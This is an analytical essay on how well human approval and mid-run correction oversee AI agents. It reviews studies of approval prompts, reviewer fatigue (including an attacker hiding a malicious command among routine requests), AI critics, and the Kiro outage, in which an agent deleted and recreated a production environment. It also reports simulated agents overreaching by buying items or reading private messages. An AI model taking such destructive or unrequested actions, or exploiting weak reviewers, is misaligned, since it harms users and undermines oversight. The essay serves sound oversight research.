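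*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the closest independent evidence. Yan registered the study plan before collecting data, then had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

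The 34 participants who had to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. That catch rate is more than four times the one in Anthropic's study. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems forgivable because many travellers would welcome it. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

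However, the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to the clearer prompts. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 requests were overreaching, the session lasted only minutes, and participants had to notice unwanted actions rather than destructive commands.

Fewer prompts didn't help within the study either. A second group of 44 people saw only 10 prompts because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The remaining 35 people first set their own rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 prompts on average but blocked just under 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching requests.

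Yan can't say why this group approved so much. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control didn't indicate how well they were protected. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study can't show what happens when a gate goes from hundreds of prompts to ten.

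Turan (2026) simulated a human reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. When this reviewer was sent all 125 actions in a set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer was sent only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though software approved some of them without asking. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's decline by hiding one malicious command among dozens of routine requests.

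As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no one has fitted the curve to real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed 83% even early in a session. If ordinary approvers are that unreliable from the start, cutting the number of prompts can't help much on its own, and most of the improvement has to come from changing what the prompts show.

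According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask for permission without giving any context, while Claude Code by default shows the raw command, which technical users can usually judge but non-technical users can't. A few systems also explain why an action is risky.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved destructive commands and three other types of sensitive action without close review. Seeing something concrete may help people judge, or careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review sensitive actions closely.

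A trial could separate the effect of the number of prompts from the effect of their quality. Researchers would randomly assign programmers to four groups. Two groups would review every command, and two would review only the consequential ones. In each pair, one group would see the raw command, and the other would see a plain description of its effects next to the original request. Participants would work for several weeks on isolated copies of their own projects, so that they knew what they wanted and planted commands could do no damage. The researchers would plant dangerous commands at random points, along with harmless ones that look alarming, to count both catches and needless refusals. They would also need to record how many people turn the prompts off. Planting several dangerous commands per person would let them check whether the same few people catch them all.

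This wouldn't take an enormous study. Even if each person saw only one planted command, about 130 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 28%, so half of Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been enough. Some of the planted commands should be ones that the automated check failed to block, because those are the only ones where a human approver behind the check adds protection. Interrupting people would be worthwhile if those given rare, informative prompts stopped most of these commands, but if they approved about 19 in 20, as Anthropic's testers did, the approval step would do little except record who approved each command.

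## Does correction during a run raise success?

People who miss most of the dangerous commands they review may still be useful when an agent is stuck or has misunderstood its task. An approver can stop an action, but a person correcting a run can also tell the agent what to do instead. Correction may rescue a run that was going to fail, but it may also confuse an agent that was doing fine, so a fair measure has to count both outcomes.

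### Counting rescued and spoiled runs

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) run an agent on the same tasks once alone and once with intervention. Each task then falls into one of four groups.

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | no change | recovery |
| Succeeds alone | disruption | no change |

The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of would-be failures that intervention rescues. The disruption rate, *d*, is the share of would-be successes that it spoils. If the agent alone fails a share *p* of its tasks, recoveries add *p* × *r* to its success rate. It would have completed the remaining 1 − *p*, so disruptions subtract (1 − *p*) × *d*. The change in success is therefore:

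*p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

Suppose a helper rescues half of the failing runs and spoils a tenth of the good ones. If the agent fails 20 tasks out of 100, the helper rescues 10 and spoils 8, a gain of 2 points. If a better agent fails only 10, the same helper rescues 5 and spoils 9, a loss of 4 points. The break-even failure rate is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. The same help can therefore start to lower the success rate as the agent improves.

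That conclusion assumes that *r* and *d* stay the same when the model changes, but they may not. A better model might respond better to correction, or its few remaining failures might be harder to rescue. Both rates also depend on the helper. Someone who interrupts 20% of the runs that were going well and spoils a quarter of those has a disruption rate of only 5%. A helper who can recognise good runs will rarely interrupt them, and so does little damage even if the agent copes badly with interruptions.

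### An AI critic that made agents worse

In these experiments, a small language model trained as a critic intervened, rather than a person. It predicted from the run so far whether the agent would fail. It did this well, with an AUROC of 0.94, which means it rated a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one about 94% of the time.

When the critic estimated a chance of failure above 60%, the software intervened, up to three times per run. It either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning to reconsider. The standard warning didn't describe the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tested both methods with and without an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence, which gave four variants.

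The three benchmarks were HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; GAIA, a set of research tasks for general assistants; and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores.

| Benchmark | Model | Success alone | Success with the critic (four variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
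| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even with the best variant for each pairing of model and benchmark, results ranged from a 30-point loss for MiniMax on GAIA to a 2.8-point gain for Qwen on ALFWorld. The critic helped only where the agents nearly always failed without it.

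The critic can have a high AUROC and still produce these results because AUROC measures how well it ranks cases, not how often it interrupts or what the interruptions do. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen alone completed 58. The critic intervened at least three times on 78 tasks. It rescued 7 of the 42 runs that had failed, a recovery rate of 17%, and spoiled 11 of the 58 that had succeeded, a disruption rate of 19%. At those rates, intervention breaks even when the agent alone fails 53% of the time. Qwen alone failed 42% of the time, so its success rate fell by 4 points.

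Choosing better moments to interrupt wouldn't have fixed this. Qwen's success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic's interruptions, and 49% when the software interrupted equally often at random. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in the film "Scream 2." The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic's objection made it search the web, and the search triggered another objection. The agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended this way rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

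Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that success on HotPotQA would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points if the critic intervened only on runs that were going to fail. For Qwen, which fails 43% of these tasks on its own, a gain of 7.7 points implies that the critic would rescue about 18% of failing runs. Even with perfect timing, then, telling a failing agent to reconsider would rarely save the run. Choosing the better of two finished runs instead would add 6.7 to 11.0 points.

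Longer messages didn't reliably help either. When the software replaced the standard warning with an explanation based on the task and the run, Qwen's success rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score when working alone, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agent's own model wrote these explanations, so they contained nothing it didn't already know. A person could supply a fact the agent lacked, such as which folder holds the report. The experiments are therefore good evidence against frequent vague warnings, but much weaker evidence about correction by someone who understands the task.

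The figures for individual models also need some caution, because the counts don't match the changes in success. MiniMax's combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions, which would leave its success almost unchanged, but its success fell by at least 25 points on both benchmarks. GLM's 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions would be a clear improvement, but its success didn't rise on either benchmark. The paper's claim that each model has characteristic recovery and disruption rates depends on these counts, but the formula doesn't, since it is only arithmetic.

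### What a 50-task pilot can detect

Because the rates vary so much, Vasudev and colleagues recommend that a team measure them before turning on intervention. The team runs about 50 tasks with and without it, then compares the agent's failure rate with the break-even rate.

In a pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, the agent failed about 89% of tasks. The estimated recovery rate (the share of failing runs that intervention saves) was 12%, and the estimated disruption rate (the share of successful runs that it breaks) was 56%. At those rates, intervention helps if the agent fails more than 82% of tasks, so it was expected to help here. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points (0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045). On the full set of 202 tasks, the best variant gained 2.8 points.

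The direction was right, but 50 tasks is a small sample. At that failure rate, one pass through them contains only five or six successes, so a different result on one of those successes changes that pass's disruption rate by almost 20 points. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time leaves only about five failures for estimating recovery. Even the full ALFWorld test, with three runs of each task, could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. A 50-task pilot can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it can't distinguish a gain of 2 points from a loss of 4.

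Agents also vary from run to run without any help. In *Before the First Edit?* (2026), only 1 of 38 pairs of coding runs with the same task and settings followed the same series of actions. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of 100 tasks, and a team runs it twice without intervening. The second run will "recover" about 16 of the first run's 20 failures and "disrupt" about 16 of its 80 successes. The net change is zero, but the apparent recovery rate is 80%. A careful pilot therefore includes a second run without help to show how many of the changes are due to chance.

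### Errors that agents fix themselves

Some failing runs recover without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents using desktop programs and websites. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the mistake a step later, and reopened the airline's site to continue.

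Agents fixed 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks by carrying on. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48. Different models did the two kinds of task, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that errors are harder to recover from on websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9% of its own desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Sonnet 3.7.

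A person who stepped in at every desktop error would be acting unnecessarily more than half the time, because the agent would have recovered on its own. Waiting two steps would let about half of those recoveries happen first. Of every 100 errors, roughly 73 would then remain, including the 45 that the agent would never fix. The share of errors worth a person's attention would therefore rise from 45% to about 62%. Waiting two steps does little harm when an agent has typed in the wrong box, but it makes no sense if the next step deletes something.

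Duan and colleagues didn't intervene in these runs, so their results show how often help would have been unnecessary, but not whether it would have rescued the other runs or harmed those already recovering. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they fixed every error, 18.0% of those on which they fixed only some, and 20.6% of those on which they fixed none. Easier tasks may produce errors that are easier to fix, which could explain the higher completion rate when every error was fixed. Still, the similar rates for fixing some errors and fixing none suggest that a helper who corrects one mistake but misses another may gain nothing.

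It would help to know in advance which errors will persist. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor that takes the goal and up to five recent steps as input. Depending on the agent, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent didn't later fix, so a person who relied on it would miss at least a quarter of them.

### Corrections that contain new information

Corrections work much better when they give the agent information it couldn't have known. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites. A language model removed a necessary detail from each instruction and wrote a follow-up message supplying it, which the researchers checked. The agent received the message 60% of the way through the run. In a comparison run, the agent never received the detail, but the evaluator still judged the result against the complete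 request.

The published counts give the following success, recovery and disruption rates.

| Model | Success without the detail | Success when told mid-run | Recovery rate | Disruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 55.2% | 49% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3% | 44.2% | 38% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 38.2% | 34% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.5% | 29.7% | 24% | 26% |
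| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% | 26.7% | 21% | 14% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8.5% | 21.8% | 18% | 36% |

Every model gained, and the strongest gained most. Opus would benefit from such messages if it failed more than about 9% of its tasks, while Mistral would have to fail more than two-thirds to benefit. Help may therefore not become harmful as agents improve. A better agent has fewer failures to rescue, but it may also use each correction better and be disrupted less often. The disruption rates are rough, since each is based on only 14 to 22 successful runs and includes chance differences between runs.

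The comparison also favours intervention, because an agent without a necessary detail can succeed only by luck. The experiment shows that late information is better than none, but not that correcting a run is better than giving a full instruction at the start.

Agents sometimes acknowledged the new information without acting on it properly. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user specified that the journey began at Randyland, a Pittsburgh art museum. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point on the map page, and its answer used the wrong route. A successful agent changed the starting point, recalculated both times and answered. A user who sees only the acknowledgment can't tell whether the agent has used the new information correctly.

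Later correction was sometimes more successful. Opus completed 47.3% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57.0% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Sonnet did slightly better with early messages (47.3%) than with late ones (42.4%). The timing results for weaker models are unreliable. From the second of the four timings onwards, the published figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website, which looks like a copying error.

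When Zou and colleagues spread the missing information over several messages, the first two helped every model. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek reached 21.2% after two messages and fell to 20.6% after three, a difference of one task.

Success also depends on the kind of correction. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on professional desktop work such as video editing and 3D design. In 152 of the tasks, a simulated user followed a script, adding instructions, interrupting after a set number of steps, answering questions or commenting on finished work. GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of these tasks and Kimi-K2.6 completed 25.7%. Both did best when the user gave concrete feedback on what to revise, and worse when an interruption required them to make a new plan. They did worst on tasks that required them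 to ask for a missing detail, because they seldom asked.

One plausible reason is that a specific revision leaves most of the finished work intact, while a change of plan forces the agent to decide what to keep. But the categories contain different tasks, so some categories may be harder than others. Wang and colleagues also did not test agents without the user's messages, which were part of the task. Their results therefore measure how well agents handle different corrections, not how much the corrections improve success.

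### What people add

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain when real people could step in whenever they liked. The study tested a browser extension that lets a user and an agent take turns. The agent proposes each action and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, click or type themselves, and then hand back control. Three of the paper's authors acted as helpers on 27 web tasks.

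| | Success | Human steps per task | Agent steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.48 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 1.14 | 6.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.15 | 4.77 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | 0 |

With GPT-4o, people stepped in 0.73 times per task on average, usually because the agent was repeating an invalid action or had clicked something obviously wrong. Out of every 100 runs, 48 would have succeeded without help. Only 5% of the assisted runs failed, so the helpers can have spoiled at most 5 of those 48. The disruption rate is therefore at most about 10%, and the recovery rate is between 90% and 100%. The break-even failure rate is at most about 9%, far below the AI critic's.

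These helpers were close to ideal because they had built the system and could do the difficult part themselves. With Llama, they took nearly half of the steps, and the agent took the final step of a successful run in only 5% of tasks. The 81% success rate mostly reflects what people can do on websites, and it is lower than the 89% they achieved alone. With GPT-4o, they achieved 95%, but on 27 tasks that is a gain of fewer than two tasks over working alone.

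A count of human steps also leaves out the time people spend watching. A person who waits the full five seconds at each of GPT-4o's 6.36 steps spends about half a minute per task waiting, in addition to the time their own steps take. Ou and colleagues don't report whether people finished sooner with the agent than without it.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) tested a less intrusive kind of help. Microsoft's system lets a user revise the agent's plan before the run and answer its questions during it. On 162 GAIA tasks, GPT-4o powered the agents and a language model without tools simulated the user. The agents completed 30.3% of tasks alone. They completed 51.9% when the simulated user ran on the same model as the agents but had access to a plan that a person had written for the task, and 42.6% when it ran on a stronger model without that plan. Information about the task seems to have helped more than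 a stronger model did, at least with these two models.

The agents asked the better-informed user for help in only 10% of tasks, so those requests can account for at most about half of the 21.6-point gain. The user had also given feedback on the plans, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents produced none. In another 6%, according to the paper, it inadvertently revealed the answer. The result is evidence that help in general raises success, but it doesn't isolate the effect of correction during a run.

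*Magentic-UI* calls the result a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But they can also interrupt a run that is going well. Participants in a separate 12-person study caught errors such as the agent choosing Monday prices when they had asked for a weekend. Most also tried to change the plan while the agent was working, with mixed results. The study didn't compare success with and without their help.

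*ParallelPilot* (2026) studied people supervising several coding agents at once. With a tool for monitoring and coordinating the agents, 14 of 16 participants completed all six programming assignments, compared with 8 of 16 without it. They also took about two and a half minutes less with the tool. It may have helped people notice problems sooner, but it also helped them divide up the work, and participants didn't rate their interventions as significantly more successful when using it. People supervised the agents in both conditions, so the results show the value of better supervision but not whether supervision itself helps.

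Guo and colleagues trained models on their recorded web sessions to predict when people would intervene. Users of an agent with this ability reported 36.8% higher satisfaction, which could be because the agent succeeded more often or because it stopped at more convenient moments.

### Separating the effect of help from the difficulty of the task

As with the Claude Code interruptions, records of ordinary use can mislead because people tend to step in when a task is already going badly. Suppose people help on 80 of 100 hard tasks and 20 of 100 easy ones, and their help raises success from 30% to 40% on hard tasks and from 90% to 95% on easy ones. The success rate will be 51% for tasks with help and 78% for tasks without it. A simple comparison would make help look harmful by 27 percentage points, even though it improved the odds on both kinds of task.

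Most of the experiments above remove this problem by running the same tasks with and without help. It is still hard to tell which part of the help mattered. A correction makes the agent pause, prompts it to think again, and may give it new information, and any of these could change the result.

*PAUSE* (2026) separates them by restoring a coding agent to the same saved point and then letting it carry on, having it reconsider by itself, or giving it a plan from another model. If the plan does better than reconsideration, the extra benefit comes from the plan's content. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's response to a person in a similar way, by comparing its actions with and without an intervention at a chosen point. It calls existing research on steering coding agents largely descriptive.

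This method would suit a study of human correction, with two additions. A different person would have to help in each continuation, because someone who has seen one ending knows what to look for in the next. Another set of agents should receive the person's information at the start, to test whether interrupting the run achieves anything that a better instruction wouldn't. The method works only where researchers can restore everything the agent has changed, so it suits a sandboxed coding project better than a live shopping site.

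For live work, a team can instead decide at random which sessions get help. *Wink* (2026) used a live A/B test to evaluate automatic course correction for coding agents. With correction, the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. These improvements are small, and neither measures whether the finished code was right. But they suggest that automatic correction can do some good when it addresses specific misbehaviour, unlike a general warning that the agent may fail.

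A company could test human help in the same way by randomly choosing which sessions have a person available to step in, as long as the agents in the other sessions can't do serious damage. It would have to compare all the sessions in each group, including those in which the person did nothing, because counting only the sessions with an intervention would again mean comparing hard tasks with easy ones.

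## Does human help hide a system's flaws?

Ordinary success figures don't show how well an agent does without human help. A company can find out by deciding at random which sessions have a person available. Help can also hide a flaw if the people who give it never tell anyone who could repair the system, or if they take the blame when the system fails.

### Assisted and unassisted success

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, and a person helped with 45 of those 80. The agent completed only 35 on its own, and we can't tell how many of the other 45 it would have completed without help. Some would have failed, while in others the person may have saved a few minutes or corrected something the agent was about to fix.

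Help may also have affected the failures. If people also helped with 12 of the 20 failed tasks, most of those would probably have failed anyway, but help sometimes disrupts a run, so it may have caused some of them. The records therefore only narrow the unassisted success rate to between 35% and 92%. The lower figure assumes that all 57 assisted runs would have failed without help, and the higher figure assumes that all would have succeeded.

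The runs that nobody touched are mostly the ones that were going smoothly anyway, so comparing their completion rate with the overall rate doesn't show whether help made a difference. The agent completed 35 of these 43 runs, or 81%, compared with 80% overall.

A better method is to withhold help at random. From the next 100 tasks of the same kind, the team picks 20 at random and has the agent do them without help, in a sandbox where its mistakes can't damage anything. Users should write their instructions before the tasks are picked, since someone who knows that the agent will get no help may write more detailed ones. The team also has to decide in advance how to respond if the agent asks a question. A standard reply such as "use your best judgement" keeps the run going without adding information.

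If the agent completes 11 of the 20 tasks it attempts without help, its estimated unassisted success rate is 55%, give or take about 22 points. If it also completes 64 of the 80 tasks for which help was available, having a person available seems to add 25 points, but the true gain could be anything from under 2 points to more than 48. Reducing the margin of error on the unassisted rate to 10 points would take about 95 runs without help, and reducing it to 5 points about 380.

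This takes fewer resources if runs can be restored to a saved point, as in *PAUSE*. Whenever someone steps in, a copy of the run continues without help, which shows whether the agent would have succeeded alone. If 20 of the 57 copies in the first example succeeded, the agent would have completed about 55 of the 100 tasks without help.

### OpenAI's research tasks

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents over six months involved at least one intervention. The hours estimate how long a person would take, not how long the agent ran. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

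The figure is a share of successes, so it doesn't give an unassisted success rate. If 70% of these tasks succeeded, fewer than 35 in every 100 succeeded without help, and if 50% succeeded, fewer than 25 did. OpenAI takes the figure as a sign that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. That's the most natural reading, but "one or more" interventions could mean an hour of joint debugging or a researcher's brief comment about file names.

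Success rates also generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents got better at working alone. If 60 of 100 tasks succeeded in January, 25 of them with help, and 80 succeeded in July, 45 with help, success would have risen by 20 points, but the agent would have completed 35 tasks without help in both months. It may still have improved in other ways, such as making better use of corrections. To tell whether agents have become more independent, readers need a separate line for success without intervention, preferably from runs where the researchers withheld help at random.

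### What a falling intervention count can mean

Tests of self-driving cars had a similar problem with counting human interventions. For years, California required companies that tested these cars with a safety driver to report disengagements. A disengagement occurred when the software gave up control because of a fault or the driver had to take over for safety. Journalists then ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

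Suppose one company drives 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads with 2 disengagements, and another drives 10,000 miles in a city centre with 10. The first company's disengagement rate is one-fifth of the second's, but its cars may have encountered far fewer cyclists and double-parked vans. The second company's drivers may also take over at the first doubt, while the first company's drivers wait. Telling drivers to wait longer would improve either company's figure and make its testing more dangerous. Companies also had some discretion over what they reported, because somebody had to judge whether safety had required the takeover.

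Even an honest count of takeovers doesn't show what the car would have done next. A company can find out by replaying the scene in a simulator without the takeover, just as a copy of an agent's run can continue without human help.

Interventions in agent runs can fall because the agent has improved, because its tasks have become easier, or because nobody is watching. The last becomes more likely as each person supervises more agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher supervising four agents at once will miss things they would have caught with one. The drop in interventions per session among Anthropic's staff could have any of these causes. A rise is no easier to interpret, since people may be giving better agents harder work.

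### Why nurses kept solving the same problems

Someone who steps in during a run usually knows that something went wrong, even if the success figures suggest otherwise, but may not tell anyone else. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. The observers saw 194 failures, or about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems that got in the way of the nurse's work, such as a missing drug or an ordinary meal delivered to a diabetic patient.

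For 93% of the problems, nurses did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One nurse who had run out of clean linen took several sets from another unit, which may well have left that unit short. Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) describes nurses repeatedly searching the nursery for security tags that had fallen off newborns' ankles. Coping with failures like these took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift.

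Only 7% of the nurses' responses drew attention to a cause, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted any mention of the problem to someone who could look into it. In one case, a new intensive-care nurse had moved a sleeping child to the cancer ward and left him on a specialised intensive-care bed. The ward's nurse returned the bed, then phoned the intensive-care manager so that the new nurse would know for next time.

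The researchers chose all but one of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, and the nurses routinely stayed late without pay, so carelessness doesn't explain the pattern. The nurses were proud of solving problems themselves and had no spare time, and 70% of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone. Each quick fix also made the unit appear to work well, so the underlying cause remained while the staff wore themselves out.

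The study is good evidence that people who work around a problem seldom report it, but weaker evidence that reporting would have solved it. One nurse said her colleagues had stopped making suggestions because nobody listened.

People who correct agents have many of the same incentives, since reporting a fault takes longer than correcting it and mostly benefits other users. Someone using a commercial agent also can't repair the model. Software teams do have one advantage, because an agent's transcript preserves the correction, while there is no such record of the borrowed linen.

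Agents can also end up in the nurses' role. OpenAI reports that its coding agents have become good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Fewer researchers now come to several teams' office hours for help with experiments, one team has stopped holding office hours, and one of the main support channels gets fewer posts. This removes a bottleneck, but if agents work around the same broken tool in 50 different runs, the team responsible for the tool may never receive a complaint. How much that matters depends on how many of the old questions were about faults rather than about how something worked.

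### The moral crumple zone

When a failure is too serious to work around, people ask who caused it. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that they often blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. The operator's blame protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. After a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, the operators misread what was happening and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident much worse, but the control room didn't show them the water level, and the plant's managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters that started the accident.

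In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking didn't work while Uber's software was driving. The driver had been looking down and may well have deserved some of the blame, but an inquiry that looked only at her would have left both software problems in place.

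Elish suspects something similar happened with Google's test cars. Human drivers generally got the blame for the cars' accidents, yet a surprising number were rear-end collisions. The Google cars may have been driving so cautiously that the people behind them couldn't predict what they would do. That problem is hard to discover if each accident is recorded as another driver's fault.

### The Kiro outage

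In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their spending, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment." Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that this change went ahead without the normally required approval from a second person.

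Amazon called the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion. The broad permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it was attempted. An engineer working by hand could also have deleted the environment, but might have chosen a less drastic repair. A badly configured role is also a fault in the system, even if a person configured it, and that person may not have been the engineer using Kiro.

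The case fits Elish's idea only in part. The engineer chose to let the agent act and so had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The label "user error" also did not stop Amazon from making peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which guards against both careless engineers and agents that overstep.

The "user error" label may do more harm to Amazon's statistics. The company told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Such evidence would have to come from incident records, which can't show a pattern if a company files every incident like this one under user error.

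A later dispute involved the same sort of classification. In March 2026, Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it. Amazon also denied, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026), that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon's account implies that the edit corrected a mistake, but if the first draft was right, the edit removed what the engineers at the meeting most needed to know.

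### Interventions as diagnostic data

A record of interventions can also expose a flaw that would otherwise be hard to find. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) uses each intervention to locate the moment when something went wrong inside the model. The agents handle one-line requests, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam, in a workspace with three items. They must either act on an item or ask a question. Four of the five small models studied asked a needless question on 82–93% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so on about 36%.

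These rates are weak evidence about agents in general, because the method needed models that sometimes but not always ask needlessly, and only 5 of 13 candidates qualified. The supervisor was also a fixed rule rather than a person. The rule was given the item the request meant and stepped in whenever the agent asked needlessly. Two people, one of them an author, judged samples of the same episodes and agreed closely with the rule.

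Zavattari and colleagues used the interventions to train probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe predicted whether the model was about to ask a question, and another whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, the internal activity matched that of a clear request even when the model went on to ask an unnecessary question. Training those models to recognise ambiguity would have targeted an ability they already had. In Phi-4, the unnecessary questions coincided with signs of uncertainty, so the same training might help. An ordinary log would have recorded only that the user answered an unnecessary question, so it would not have distinguished Phi-4 from the other four.

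The researchers wrote software that altered Qwen2.5-3B's internal activity when a request looked clear but the model was about to ask a question. In three sets of 200 episodes, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions led to more interventions in every set. However, the alteration also made the agent act on a few more ambiguous requests, which is usually a worse mistake than asking.

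This test also gives another example of how intervention counts can mislead. The simulated supervisor watched fewer episodes as its trust in the agent grew, down to 1 in 20. In the second set, it never intervened after the repair, even though 17 failures remained, all in episodes it hadn't watched.

Another fault was in the harness, which didn't show the agent its own previous question. In an early version of the experiment, three models asked a reasonable question, received the answer, and asked again in 45–67% of episodes. Once the harness showed the previous question, the repetition stopped in both of the models that the researchers retested. Retraining would have been a mistake, because it might have taught the models never to ask a second question, even when they needed to. Zavattari and colleagues recommend trying easy changes to the harness before looking for a fault inside the model.

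Real interventions will be harder to learn from than these, which follow a fixed rule, happen for one reason, and always supply the right answer. A user may intervene for several reasons without explaining any of them, and may sometimes be wrong.

### Logging, classifying and acting on interventions

Whether human help hides a flaw or helps diagnose it depends largely on what people do with the record afterwards. A useful entry includes what the agent was about to do, what the person did instead, and what the person knew that the agent didn't. A transcript usually contains the first two, but often only the user knows the third. A long form would give busy people the kind of extra work that the nurses skipped, so a one-line reason may be the most a team can expect.

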